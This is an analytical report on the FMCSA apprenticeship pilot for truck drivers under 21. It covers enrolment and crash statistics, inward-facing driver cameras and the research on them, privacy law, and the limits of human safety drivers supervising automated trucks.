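In its prepared statement for the July 2025 hearing, which is in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, the American Trucking Associations cited Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) figures for the pilot. By the end of 2024, 68 apprentices had applied and 36 had completed probation, and FMCSA had approved 59 companies and 139 experienced drivers.

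The numbers had barely changed by 30 June 2025, the date of FMCSA's last published figures. The *Safe Driver Apprenticeship Pilot Program Quarterly Program Update* (2025) lists 80 apprentice applications, 62 approved companies and 141 approved experienced drivers. Of the 76 apprentices FMCSA accepted, 42 had finished both probation periods, 30 had left without finishing, and four were still on probation. Only 23 apprentices were active in the pilot, less than 1 percent of the number Congress allowed.

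Among the 30 who left early, 16 withdrew, eight were no longer with their employer, and six turned 21. Some of the eight might have driven badly, but the figures do not include reasons. The six who turned 21 should not be counted as failures, since a driver can cross state lines without the pilot at that age.

Experienced drivers were easier to find than apprentices. FMCSA rejected only one of the 153 who applied and approved nearly two for every apprentice it accepted. But it rejected 88 of the 211 companies that applied because they did not meet its safety standards, and another 55 withdrew. Whether or not the camera condition discouraged companies, the small number of participants limits what anyone can learn about safety from the pilot.

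### What a crash-free record can show

ATA's best evidence for the pilot was its safety record. According to ATA's statement, the apprentices had driven more than 1.25 million miles and 23,500 hours interstate, and none had been in a reportable crash. A crash is reportable if it kills someone, injures someone who needs medical treatment away from the scene, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow.

This is a good result, but reportable crashes are so rare that a group can easily drive a million miles without one. How high could the apprentices' true crash rate have been if they had no crashes over that distance?

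If the apprentices crash at an average rate of r per mile, and one crash does not make another more likely, the chance of no crashes in n miles is $e^{-rn}$. For this chance to be 5 percent, rn has to be about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3, so the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use it as the 95 percent upper limit on a rate when they have seen no events. For 1.25 million miles, the limit is 2.4 crashes per million miles. If the apprentices' true rate had been higher than that, they would have had less than a 5 percent chance of having no crashes.

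The ordinary rate for large trucks is lower than this limit. FMCSA's *Supporting Statement*, its statistical plan for the pilot, gives 1.5 fatal crashes, 38 injury crashes and 130.6 crashes with only property damage per 100 million miles. Some of the property-damage crashes are too minor to report, and the plan does not count those separately. The rate for reportable crashes is therefore between about 0.4 per million miles, if no property-damage crashes are included, and 1.7, if all of them are.

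The data do not rule out that the apprentices crashed about 40 percent more often than ordinary truck drivers, using the higher figure, or six times as often, using the lower one. They also do not rule out that the apprentices were much safer than average.

Over 1.25 million miles, a group of drivers with the usual crash rate would expect between 0.5 and 2.1 reportable crashes, and would have a 12 to 61 percent chance of having none. A clean record is therefore mildly encouraging, but ordinary drivers could have achieved it with a little luck. To bring the upper limit on their crash rate down to the ordinary rate, the apprentices would have needed about 1.8 million crash-free miles if the ordinary rate is 1.7 per million miles, and about 7.6 million if it is 0.4. The same arithmetic applies to a small fleet of driverless trucks.

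ATA's footnote probably misdates the mileage figure. It attributes the figure to an FMCSA briefing on 11 April 2023, only five months after the agency began collecting data on apprentices. FMCSA's plan assumed that a driver would cover 100,000 miles a year. At that pace, 30 apprentices would have had to drive full-time from the first day to reach 1.25 million miles by April, but the agency had accepted only 36 by the end of the year. If the date is right, the apprentices had driven considerably further by the time of the hearing, and the upper limit would be lower than 2.4.

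ATA later gave a larger figure, telling FMCSA in November 2025 that the quarterly reports showed "millions of miles" without a reportable crash. Three million crash-free miles would reduce the upper limit to one crash per million miles, which would start to look reassuring if the ordinary rate is near 1.7, but not if it is near 0.4. However, the last quarterly update contains only counts of companies and drivers, with no mileage or crash figures.

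FMCSA had planned for far more data. It expected 3,000 apprentices, each driving 100,000 miles a year for three years, to cover roughly a billion miles and have about 1,306 property-damage crashes, 380 injury crashes and 15 fatal crashes. The 1.25 million miles in ATA's statement are about an eighth of 1 percent of that mileage. According to the agency's plan, the expected number of crashes starts to become substantial at around 50 million miles.

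The planned statistical test would have worked poorly on so little data. FMCSA planned to start from the assumption, or null hypothesis, that apprentices were at least as safe as other interstate drivers, and to look for evidence that they were more dangerous. A serious difference would almost certainly have appeared over a billion miles, but with only one or two million, the test would probably find nothing even if apprentices crashed somewhat more often. Congress asked whether the pilot was as safe as ordinary driving by people aged 21 or older, and finding no difference in such a small sample does not answer that.

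### Selection and the missing control group

More miles would have solved only part of the problem, because the apprentices and their employers were not typical. A company could join only if its crash rate and the rate at which inspectors ordered its drivers or trucks off the road were no higher than the national averages. FMCSA gave priority to the companies with the best records. It then screened the apprentices and could remove anyone who seemed dangerous during the pilot. According to the Congressional Research Service, FMCSA removed one apprentice for safety reasons in late 2023.

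These are sensible precautions when teenagers are driving heavy trucks, but they would tend to make the results look better than those of a wider programme. FMCSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) acknowledges that removing unsafe drivers or companies might bias the data. The agency expected that knowing who had left for safety reasons would help it limit the bias. That would help with removals during the pilot, but not with companies FMCSA had turned away at the start.

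The best comparison would have been with new drivers aged 21 to 25 at the same companies, in trucks with the same equipment. In 2020, FMCSA considered recruiting a control group, and most commenters thought companies could find enough drivers, although small companies might struggle. The agency decided instead to use existing data on all interstate commercial drivers outside the pilot, about four million people, as the comparison group.

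That comparison could mislead in either direction. Apprentices had automatic braking and a speed limiter during probation and worked for companies with good safety records, which should have made them look safer than they would be elsewhere. But they were beginners, while most of the four million were not. An apprentice could crash more often than a driver with 20 years' experience and still be no worse than a 23-year-old in their first month on the job.

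The pilot also could not isolate the effect of supervision. Every apprentice on probation had an experienced driver, so there was no comparison group with the same truck and employer but no supervisor. If the apprentices really were safer than expected, the reason might have been the experienced driver, the braking system, the speed limiter or the careful choice of companies.

Congress required FMCSA's final report to compare each apprentice's safety record before, during and after probation. If crashes or hard braking became more common once the experienced driver had left the cab, that would suggest that the supervision had been useful. The effect would be hard to measure exactly, because apprentices also gain experience over time and might improve even without a supervisor. With 42 people completing probation, hard braking would probably be more informative than crashes because it happens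 more often.

### What happened after the pilot expired

The pilot ended on 7 November 2025. FMCSA told Trucking Dive that it had offered exemptions to apprentices who had completed their training but were not yet 21, so they could keep driving between states until their 21st birthdays. ATA had warned the Senate that apprentices still on probation would lose their progress.

That month ATA asked FMCSA for a five-year exemption so that companies from the pilot could keep taking on and training apprentices. An exemption must meet essentially the same safety test as a pilot, but FMCSA can renew it, so ATA's request would avoid the three-year limit. ATA argued, among other things, that the pilot must have been as safe as the ordinary rules because FMCSA had not ended it early. FMCSA pointed out that the pilot had ended, as the law required. The argument is weak anyway. FMCSA would have stopped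 the pilot if it had seen a clear danger, but a group this small could have been somewhat more dangerous than average without anyone noticing.

The agency took comments until late February 2026. The Truckload Carriers Association and other industry groups supported the request as a way to bring in new workers, while OOIDA, Advocates and several groups representing crash victims opposed it. FreightWaves' *Safety groups urge FMCSA to kill SDAP extension* (SDAP is the pilot's abbreviation) reports that the Truck Safety Coalition and two allied groups called the pilot a "boondoggle" that had failed to produce meaningful results. The groups were right that the results were thin, but thin results are not evidence that apprentices are either dangerous or safe.

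FMCSA seemed inclined to wait for its own analysis. In FreightWaves' *FMCSA signals no fast track for teen-driver program extension*, the agency said it was reviewing the data and might recommend next steps in its report to Congress. The report was due on 7 March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, FMCSA had still not published it in September, and the service's November update mentions no decision on ATA's request. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents truck inspectors, had made its support for the request conditional on the report.

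FMCSA did send Congress a more general document, the *Waivers, Exemptions, and Pilot Programs Report to Congress* (2026), which states that the agency had observed "no adverse impacts" on safety in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. That statement covers every waiver, exemption and pilot the agency ran in those years, including medical exemptions for more than a thousand drivers, but not the apprentice pilot's last year. It also includes no comparison with other drivers, so it cannot replace the final report.

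Section 5401 of the BUILD America 250 Act, the House highway bill that Spear endorsed in June 2026, would extend the pilot for its former participants. A separate bill, the DRIVE-SAFE Act, would create a permanent apprenticeship programme much like the pilot.

### OOIDA's 150-mile alternative

OOIDA wanted to limit where young drivers could go. It supported the ROUTE Act, which would let drivers under 21 cross state lines if they stayed within 150 air miles of the place where they normally report for work, according to CDLLife's *ATA asks feds to allow trucking companies that participated in pilot*. That limit is about 173 ordinary miles in a straight line, because an air mile is slightly longer than an ordinary mile.

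The proposal would fix the oddest result of the age rule by letting a 19-year-old in Kansas City deliver on both sides of the river. The driver would usually be home at night. Local drivers can learn their roads, and a manager or a more experienced colleague is never far away. The limit would also keep young drivers out of the long-distance market, where many of OOIDA's members work. OOIDA argued that large companies wanted the pilot to hire the cheapest labour available, so its concerns were economic as well as about safety.

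FMCSA had already considered and rejected a distance limit for the apprentice pilot. Most commenters on the question in 2020 opposed a limit, and one argued that it would defeat the purpose of the pilot and prevent a true comparison with other interstate drivers. FMCSA adopted the majority's reasons and noted that section 23022 contained no limit.

This is a good reply for the pilot, because a study of short trips would reveal little about how teenagers cope with long ones. It is a weaker objection to a permanent rule, which does not have to produce data. A better objection is that short trips are not necessarily safer per mile. Local drivers spend more time among junctions, pedestrians and loading docks, while long-distance drivers spend more time on interstates, where traffic is faster but simpler. Long trips have their own dangers, particularly fatigue and unfamiliar weather or mountain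 roads.

A distance limit restricts the situations a young driver can get into, but it doesn't correct the driver's mistakes as an experienced supervisor can. Congress could combine the two, for instance by requiring supervision at first and then allowing solo driving only within 150 air miles until the driver turned 21. FMCSA collected data on the length of apprentices' trips, so its final report could compare short trips with long ones, although with 76 apprentices the comparison would be very rough.

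## Inward-facing cameras in the apprentice pilot and on the road

An inward-facing camera is usually mounted on a truck's windscreen and points back at the driver. Trucking companies use it to check whether drivers watch the road, hold a phone, wear a seat belt or fall asleep. For more than a year and a half, companies in the apprentice pilot had to have one in any truck an apprentice drove, even with an experienced driver in the next seat. At the hearing, Spear and Pugh disagreed about whether this requirement contributed to the pilot's low enrolment.

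### How FMCSA added the camera and Congress removed it

In section 23022, Congress required a forward-facing camera but not one facing the driver. When FMCSA established the pilot on 14 January 2022, it copied the statute's equipment list without additions. It did add a requirement that companies register their apprenticeships with the Department of Labor, which sets standards for apprentices in many trades.

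Six months later, FMCSA announced that it would require both inward-facing and road-facing cameras for as long as an apprentice took part, "to be able to collect adequate safety data". *Agency Information Collection Activities; Renewal of an Approved Information Collection* (2022), published on 11 July, records the decision. FMCSA had asked for public comment on the forms it would use to collect data, which needed approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The Truck Safety Coalition and two allied groups urged FMCSA to end the pilot at once or, failing that, to require cameras facing both ways. Samsara, which sells such cameras to trucking companies, supported the pilot and also asked for both.

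FMCSA turned down the groups' other requests. It would not require speed limiters or automatic braking after probation, because that might shut out small companies, but it did not explain why those companies would find a second camera easier to manage. It also refused to audit every company within 18 months, because that would take staff away from companies with known safety problems. In its supporting statement for the same forms, FMCSA said it had required no safety technology beyond what the law did, but later in the document it accepted the inward-facing camera.

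FMCSA wanted the camera for research because drowsiness and phone use, unlike crashes, are common enough to count even in a small group of drivers. Each month, companies had to send a summary with the driver's identification number and the date, time and type of each event. FMCSA did not require the footage, although the researchers could ask to see it.

On 9 March 2024, President Biden signed the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024. Section 422, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, barred using federal funds to require inward-facing cameras or Labor Department registration as a condition of joining the pilot. FMCSA formally dropped both conditions in a notice on 14 May. Companies could keep their cameras and choose whether to report the alerts.

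The May notice wrongly dates the camera condition to the notice of January 2022. FMCSA added the condition 15 days before it began taking applications from companies on 26 July 2022, so until 2024 every company that applied had to accept a camera. The condition's effect therefore cannot be judged against an earlier period without cameras.

Some trade reports wrongly said that Congress had also lifted the forward-facing camera requirement. FMCSA left its other conditions unchanged. In June 2024, its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Renewal of an Approved Information Collection Request* still listed forward-facing video as required and in-cab video as optional.

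### Whether the experienced driver made the camera unnecessary

By the July 2025 hearing, the camera condition had been gone for 16 months, but neither Young nor Spear mentioned this when they blamed the Biden administration's extra requirements for the poor turnout.

Spear argued that apprentices already had a supervisor beside them, which was true during the two probation periods. But FMCSA had required the camera until the apprentice left the pilot or turned 21, and the experienced driver could leave the cab after 400 hours. An apprentice who finished probation at 18 and a half might then have driven alone for two and a half years. Spear's reasoning supported doing without the camera during probation, but it would favour having one afterwards.

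He also treated the camera as a second supervisor, whereas FMCSA had justified it as a source of data. An experienced driver may notice an apprentice looking at a phone and intervene, but does not normally send anyone a dated record. When a commenter suggested anonymous surveys of trainers and apprentices to check that companies were following the rules, FMCSA replied that its monthly data would show any breaches. A camera with a wide enough view could also have shown whether the experienced driver was in the passenger seat and awake.

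Pugh raised a different objection. In the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, he calls it "funny" that people who opposed cameras for drivers aged 18 to 21 wanted a new law on independent contractors to include them for owner-operators with perhaps 20 or 30 years' experience. A court may decide that an owner-operator is really an employee if a company controls the work too closely, so companies have an interest in laws that let them require safety equipment without that risk.

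ATA could reply that it objects to the government requiring cameras, not to companies choosing to require them. That position is consistent, but it has little to do with whether the driver is supervised. On safety grounds alone, it is hard to see why a veteran driving alone needs a camera more than a 19-year-old driving alone.

### Enrolment after the change

If the camera had been a major obstacle, enrolment should have risen once Congress removed it. FMCSA's quarterly updates make a rough test possible.

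| Date | Company applications to date | Companies approved | Apprentice applications to date | Apprentices active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | 116 | 35 | 43 | 30 |
| 26 June 2024 | 127 | 45 | 50 | 29 |
| 2 October 2024 | 189 | 74 | 59 | 30 |
| 31 March 2025 | 206 | 61 | 76 | 28 |
| 30 June 2025 | 211 | 62 | 80 | 23 |

The last column adds apprentices on probation to those who had finished it and were still driving in the pilot.

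Companies responded with 62 applications between late June and early October 2024, up from four in the first three months of the year. FMCSA rejected 34 companies that summer, so more than half of the new applicants probably failed its safety criteria. The number of approved companies still rose to 74, according to FMCSA, before withdrawals brought it back to 59 at the end of the year.

There was no similar rise among apprentices. About 2.5 a month applied both between November 2022 and March 2024 and over the following 15 months. With numbers this small, the underlying rate could have risen by as much as half without a clear increase in applications, but that would have meant only one or two more applicants a month.

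The companies already in the pilot are the best evidence that the camera requirement was not the main cause of low participation. FMCSA's June 2025 figures mean that at least 39 of the 62 approved companies had no active apprentice, even though they had met the safety criteria and the government no longer required them to have an inward-facing camera.

Pugh was therefore closer to the truth than Spear, although he went too far if he meant that cameras had discouraged nobody. Some of the 62 companies that applied in the summer of 2024 may well have stayed away until then because of the cameras. Congress removed the camera and registration conditions together, so the summer's applications cannot show which condition had mattered more.

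### Other reasons for the low numbers

The evidence about registration is more direct. On 28 March 2024, FMCSA listed 37 companies that had met all its safety criteria and were waiting only for a Labor Department registration. It had approved 35. The 37 had applied while the camera condition was in force, so the camera had evidently not deterred them from applying.

Most of these companies still did not join after the registration condition was removed. FMCSA's contractor invited them to join, and in June FMCSA reported that 31 had not confirmed they were still interested. By October the agency had stopped listing companies as waiting for registration, and the number of withdrawals had risen from 5 to 35. Registration had delayed these companies, but by the time the condition was removed, most seem to have lost interest or found they could manage without teenage drivers.

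Some commenters complained that the registration condition was burdensome and that Congress had not asked for it. FMCSA acknowledged that the statute did not require it, but argued that the Labor Department's rules would protect apprentices from coercion and unfair pay, both of which could lead to unsafe driving.

The pilot's short duration probably discouraged some companies near the end. A company that joined in October 2024 had 13 months left to recruit an apprentice, put them through several weeks of probation and get some use from a driver who could cross state lines. According to FMCSA, the number of apprentices on probation fell from 11 to 4 between March and June 2025, as one would expect with the deadline approaching. But the deadline can't explain why only 36 apprentices applied by the end of 2023, when the pilot had almost two years left.

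Insurance is a plausible obstacle at every stage. Companies had to prove that they had cover for each apprentice, and FMCSA predicted in 2022 that the cost of insuring young drivers might limit who could take part. When a member of the public asked who would insure them, the agency said it was not in a position to answer. Young told the hearing, without giving a source, that drivers aged 18 to 21 had lower insurance rates than those slightly older, and speculated that the younger group was unusually motivated. Testing the insurance explanation would require comparing the premiums quoted to companies that joined with those quoted to companies that stayed out, but FMCSA's updates contain no premiums.

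The pilot may also have had too few people to recruit, because not many 18-year-olds have the commercial licence it required. Pitt Ohio Express, a trucking company, asked FMCSA in 2023 for an exemption from the licence requirements for pilot participants under 21, arguing that more apprentices would then take part. FMCSA refused in May 2024 because it had too little information to judge the effect on safety.

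The remaining explanation is that companies did not want many apprentices on these terms. According to Spear, 49 states let an 18-year-old drive a truck within their borders with no comparable training standards. A company with enough local work could hire the same teenager without paying a second driver or sending monthly reports. In its 2022 cost estimates, FMCSA valued a truck driver's time at $31.91 an hour with benefits. At that rate, the minimum 240 hours of an experienced driver's time would cost about $7,700 per apprentice. Compared with that, the price of a camera was unlikely to decide whether a company took part, so any effect the cameras had probably came from drivers' dislike of being filmed or companies' worries about lawsuits.

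OOIDA denies that there was a driver shortage. In a letter quoted by FreightWaves, it argued that trucking already had too much capacity and that young recruits would push wages down. Low participation in the pilot fits that view, since a company desperate for drivers would probably have accepted a camera and some paperwork. But a company could also be short of drivers and still consider an 18-year-old too expensive to insure or supervise. CDLLife's *Truckers tell FMCSA to put the brakes on pilot program* quotes ATA conceding that participation "has been low" while maintaining that the outlook would be promising if the pilot continued.

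### How the cameras work

The simplest systems record all the time but save only short clips. The camera keeps overwriting its memory until a sensor detects hard braking, a sharp swerve or an impact. It then saves a clip that might begin eight seconds before the trigger and end four seconds after it, which is often enough to show whether the driver was looking at the road when the trouble began. If a driver looks at a phone for ten seconds and nothing triggers the sensor, the system saves no clip.

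Other systems store continuous video for hours or days, so a manager can go back to any moment. This is useful after a collision too gentle to trigger a clip. It also gives the company a recording of the driver's whole working day, including lunch breaks.

Newer cameras use software to analyse the driver's face as the truck moves. An infrared light lets the camera work at night. The software finds points such as the corners of the eyes, estimates which way the head and eyes are turned, and measures how far the eyelids are open. It can then classify what it detects as, for instance, a long look away from the road or the posture of someone holding a phone to their ear.

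To detect drowsiness, engineers often use a measure called PERCLOS, the percentage of time for which the eyelids cover at least 80 percent of the pupils:

$$\text{PERCLOS}=\frac{\text{time with eyes at least 80\% closed}}{\text{total time observed}}\times 100$$

If a driver's eyes are that far closed for nine seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 15 percent. Ordinary blinks last a fraction of a second and add little to the total. A system may also sound an alarm after a single long closure, because a truck at 65 miles per hour travels about 95 feet every second.

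The camera may immediately sound an alarm or play a spoken message to the driver. It may also send a clip to the system's supplier, where a reviewer checks it before passing it to the driver's employer. A safety manager then decides whether to discuss it with the driver, and the two sometimes watch the clip together. Companies call this conversation coaching, and it may take place days after the event.

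Human review matters because the software classifies so many glances. If a driver checked the mirrors 2,000 times in a shift and the software misread one check in 200 as inattention, the driver would get ten false alarms a shift. Sunglasses and low sun can also cause errors. A driver who hears many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

### What a camera notices and what a passenger notices

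The camera watches the driver's eyes throughout the trip, which no passenger could do. An experienced driver in the passenger seat mostly watches the road, sees the apprentice from the side, and might miss eyelids that droop for a second. The experienced driver also gets tired, while the camera applies the same threshold throughout the shift. It also keeps a record that does not depend on anyone's memory or on whether the two drivers like each other.

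A good passenger can catch mistakes that a camera trained to recognise inattention would not detect. An apprentice may be watching the road carefully and still miss the brake lights half a mile ahead, or take a curve too fast for a load that can shift. The passenger can point out the mistake before it becomes dangerous, and can explain it. They can also tell whether an apprentice has looked away from the road for a good reason.

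A passenger can also distract the driver, and an apprentice may behave better with a supervisor in the cab than alone. Companies could use both an experienced driver and an inward-facing camera during training, so that each covers the other's weaknesses, then rely on the camera when the experienced driver leaves. The same cameras can check whether a safety driver in an automated truck is watching the road.

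### Do the cameras make driving safer?

Most of the evidence concerns cameras combined with coaching, and it is stronger for reducing risky driving than for reducing crashes. In *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors in commercial vehicle operations* (2011), Hickman and Hanowski followed drivers at two trucking companies for 17 weeks on their normal deliveries. For the first four weeks, the cameras recorded, but managers could not see the clips and the feedback light was off. For the next 13 weeks, the light was on and managers coached drivers about the clips. Safety-related events per mile fell by about 38 percent at one company and 52 percent at the other.

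The coaching and the light probably explain the fall, since the cameras were running in both periods, but the study cannot separate their effects. It also had no control group, so changes in traffic, weather or routes over the 17 weeks might have contributed. Drivers might also have become more careful because they knew researchers were interested in them.

Bell and colleagues (2017) came closer to isolating the effect of coaching in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers*. They collected data for about two years from 315 vehicles in local trucking and oil and gas field services. In one period, drivers in the intervention group saw a warning light after a harsh manoeuvre. In another, they also watched video of their driving with a supervisor who coached them. The light alone had no clear effect compared with a control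 group. With coaching added, the odds of risky driving fell to roughly half of what the control group's record would suggest.

A company that never reviews the clips should therefore not expect much from this older kind of camera system. Drowsiness alarms may be different, because a driver who is falling asleep needs a warning immediately rather than a conversation days later.

Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) examined such alarms in *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue in real-world commercial transport operations*, using data from a system that monitors drivers' eyes. Alarms in the cab reduced fatigue events by 66 percent compared with a period in which drivers received no feedback. When someone at the driver's company was also alerted to each event immediately, the reduction was 95 percent.

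These effects are large, but the device that warned the drivers also counted the events. Some drivers may have learned to avoid setting it off without being any less tired, perhaps by opening their eyes wide when they expected an alarm. The companies may also have changed shifts or sent tired drivers home, which would have improved safety, but not through the camera alone.

A fall in risky driving probably means fewer crashes, though not necessarily in the same proportion. A camera could halve phone use but have little effect on crashes caused by bad brakes or other motorists. None of these studies tested apprentices, who might gain more from coaching because they have more to learn.

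The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), ATA's research arm, is now collecting better evidence on outcomes. In June 2026 it invited companies to join a study of in-cab monitoring, according to CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles* (2026). In its *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form*, ATRI asks companies that have fully installed the cameras for one year of figures from before installation and one year from after. A separate survey covers companies without the cameras.

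A comparison group is important because companies often buy safety equipment after a bad year. If a fleet that averages 20 crashes a year has 27 by bad luck, installs cameras, and returns to 20 the next year, its crashes will have fallen by 26 percent even if the cameras did nothing. Comparing it with similar fleets without cameras would help, especially if they had also just had a bad year. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the cameras from that of automatic braking or new training introduced at the same time. Companies pleased with their results may also be more willing to share them.

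### What drivers think of them

Drivers who have inward-facing cameras mostly dislike them. In 2023 ATRI reported that 650 current users gave them an average approval score of 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10. Fleet News Daily's *ATRI Launches Survey to Gather Truck Driver Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (2022) says earlier research found drivers very positive about cameras that face the road. Drivers evidently don't object to recording itself. Inward-facing cameras mainly collect evidence about the driver, rather than footage of the road that can prove somebody else caused a crash.

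ATRI attributed the low score partly to drivers' limited experience with a fairly new technology that companies use in many different ways. Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* names privacy as a primary reason. Lack of familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the 650 drivers who gave the score were already using the cameras. The 2.24 average may be somewhat too low if annoyed drivers were more likely to answer the survey, but the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for drivers overall to approve of the cameras.

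ATA's interest does not obviously bias the result, because many of its member companies might like to install cameras without an argument, yet its own research institute found that their drivers objected. Wendt (2023), in *Research*, lists drivers' privacy among the reasons trucking companies had not adopted the cameras more widely, despite knowing their safety benefits. Camden, Glenn and colleagues at Virginia Tech thought acceptance was enough of a problem to write a report on how to speed it up, *Fleet-based Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022).

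How a company uses the video probably matters as much as the camera itself. In *Highlighted Research*, ATRI recommends that companies limit access to footage to safety managers as far as possible. A driver might accept a trained manager reviewing ten seconds of hard braking but object to a dispatcher watching them eat. The objection is stronger for long-distance drivers, who often sleep in the truck and may have nowhere else to be alone for several days. A lens cover that closes when the driver is off duty would address part of this, as would a system that saves clips only after a trigger.

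### Privacy law and lawsuits

Face-analysing cameras raise a question of biometric privacy law that ordinary video does not. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to give written notice and obtain written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A company with 500 drivers could therefore owe between $500,000 and $2.5 million. In 2024 the state changed the law so that repeated scans of the same person no longer increase the damages. Texas also restricts the use of face scans, but only its attorney general can enforce the law.

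In *Karling v. Samsara* (2022), a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a truck driver's claim that Samsara's cameras had collected his facial data without the required consent. The ruling did not decide whether the claim was true. Much depends on the system, because software that recognises a driver's face to log them in identifies a person, while software that measures only the gap between the eyelids might not. Lawyers can argue about whether those eyelid measurements count as a scan of face geometry. A company based in another state may need to consider Illinois law if its drivers live or work there.

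FMCSA required both apprentices and experienced drivers in the pilot to sign a consent form approved by a research ethics board, and it promised to leave names out of its reports. But it could promise confidentiality only as far as the law allowed, and the video stayed with the employer.

After a serious crash, lawyers for either side can usually demand relevant footage. It may clear the driver, for example by showing that they were watching the road when a car cut in front, or it may show them typing on a phone. A company can face penalties in court for destroying video it has a duty to keep, so it takes a legal risk if it switches off the camera or loses the memory card after a crash.

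Older clips can also matter. If a camera recorded a driver using a phone 12 times in the month before a crash and no manager spoke to the driver about it, the injured person's lawyer may argue that the company knew about the danger and ignored it. A company without a camera could say it did not know. This gives some companies a reason to avoid inward-facing cameras, and gives companies that have them a reason to follow up on what they record. The coaching studies suggest that following up is also safer.

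### Use in 2025 and 2026

No general federal rule requires an inward-facing camera in an ordinary truck. Companies decide whether to install one, whether it records continuously and who may watch. Owner-operators under contract to a larger company may have to accept its cameras or look for work elsewhere, which was Pugh's complaint.

The cameras are nevertheless spreading. In announcing its 2026 study, ATRI said trucking companies were increasingly adopting in-cab monitoring alongside other safety technology. Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams* also describes the cameras as increasingly common, though neither source gives the share of trucks that have them.

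Congress has not returned to the idea of requiring inward-facing cameras for apprentices. The DRIVE-SAFE Act, the bill for a permanent apprenticeship programme, would require forward-facing cameras in apprentices' trucks, as section 23022 did. Companies could still add inward-facing cameras under the bill, and these might be most useful after the experienced driver has left the cab.

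## What a human supervisor in an automated truck can and cannot do

A safety driver must be ready to correct an automated driving system (ADS) at any moment, which is difficult when the truck has driven itself well for hours. Safety drivers matter while developers are testing a system, and they would still matter afterwards if a human-operator requirement made somebody responsible for correcting the system's mistakes.

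### The steps of a takeover

To intervene, a safety driver has to watch the road, notice a problem, decide what to do, take control and steady the vehicle. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of alerts that use smell and sound, describes much the same sequence for drivers using a Level 3 system. Those drivers get a request to take over, but a safety driver may get no warning, because an ADS cannot warn anyone about a hazard it has not detected.

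Long stretches of watching with nothing else to do make people sleepy and slower to respond, which researchers call passive fatigue. The smell-and-sound study used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving to examine drivers in this condition, far less time than a safety driver's shift.

It is less certain how much of the tiredness comes from automation. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, a 2023 study on real roads, compared automated driving with a strict control condition and suggested that automation may tire drivers less than some earlier research had implied. Someone who falls asleep in a car that is steering itself might also have fallen asleep in an ordinary car and driven off the road. The same could be true of truck drivers on long night drives, but even a safety driver who is wide awake can miss a mistake.

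A human supervisor may miss a failure because of misplaced trust in the automation, known as automation complacency. The National Transportation Safety Board reviewed research on this problem after a fatal crash in 2018. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. A supervisor is therefore likely to become less reliable as the automated driving system improves.

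Suppose the automated system in a test truck fails once every 1,000 miles in a way that requires the safety driver to intervene, and the driver catches 99 percent of these failures. Over a million miles, the driver misses 10 of 1,000 failures. Engineers then improve the system so that it fails once every 50,000 miles. A driver who covers 500 miles a day now goes about 100 working days between failures and catches only 80 percent of them, missing 4 of 20 over a million miles. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a truck can become safer overall while its safety driver gets worse at catching failures. The driver also contributes less, catching 16 failures per million miles instead of 990.

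Deciding what to do can be harder for a safety driver than for somebody already driving. An ordinary driver who sees brake lights ahead brakes, but a safety driver must first judge whether the automated driving system has detected them and is about to brake. Stepping in every time would make the test useless, but waiting leaves less distance to stop. A safety driver who has looked away must also work out what is in the next lane before swerving into it.

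A driver who takes control quickly may still brake abruptly or swerve. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a 2023 car-simulator study, 32 people used a Level 2 system that reached the limit of its steering in a bend. They began to steer after roughly 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, which is not slow, but all of them crossed into the oncoming lane. In a second test the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 did not press the accelerator to override it, although researchers had told half the group how the system worked.

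Driving skill helps at this stage. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* compared 26 novices with 25 experienced drivers in a Level 3 simulator, and the experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and moved sideways less sharply after taking over. Safety drivers could plausibly lose some of this skill after months of mostly watching, but an experiment lasting an hour or two cannot measure that loss. Companies could reduce the risk by having safety drivers do some ordinary driving every week.

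### How far a truck travels before the driver acts

At 65 miles per hour, a truck covers about 95 feet every second. It then needs room to brake. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* requires most new heavy tractors, the front part of a tractor-trailer, to stop within 250 feet from 60 miles per hour when fully loaded. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so the equivalent at 65 is:

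$$250\times\left(\frac{65}{60}\right)^2\approx 293\text{ feet}$$

The table adds this to the distance the truck covers before the safety driver brakes. The last column assumes that a stopped vehicle is blocking the lane 700 feet ahead when the safety driver first needs to take over, and that the ADS does not slow the truck.

| Time before the human brakes | Distance covered in that time | Total stopping distance | What happens at 700 feet |
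|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 190 feet | 480 feet | The truck stops about 220 feet short |
| 5 seconds | 480 feet | 770 feet | The truck hits the vehicle at about 32 mph |
| 10 seconds | 950 feet | 1,250 feet | The truck hits the vehicle at 65 mph |

The braking figure is a legal maximum for a new tractor under test conditions. Many trucks stop in a shorter distance, but worn brakes or a wet road can lengthen it. The driver's delay before braking matters more, because if it exceeds about three seconds, the truck travels farther before braking than during it.

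Steering around an obstacle would take less distance than stopping, provided the next lane is empty. But a sudden swerve can tip over a loaded trailer, so a safety driver who reacts late may have no safe option.

### What takeover experiments have measured

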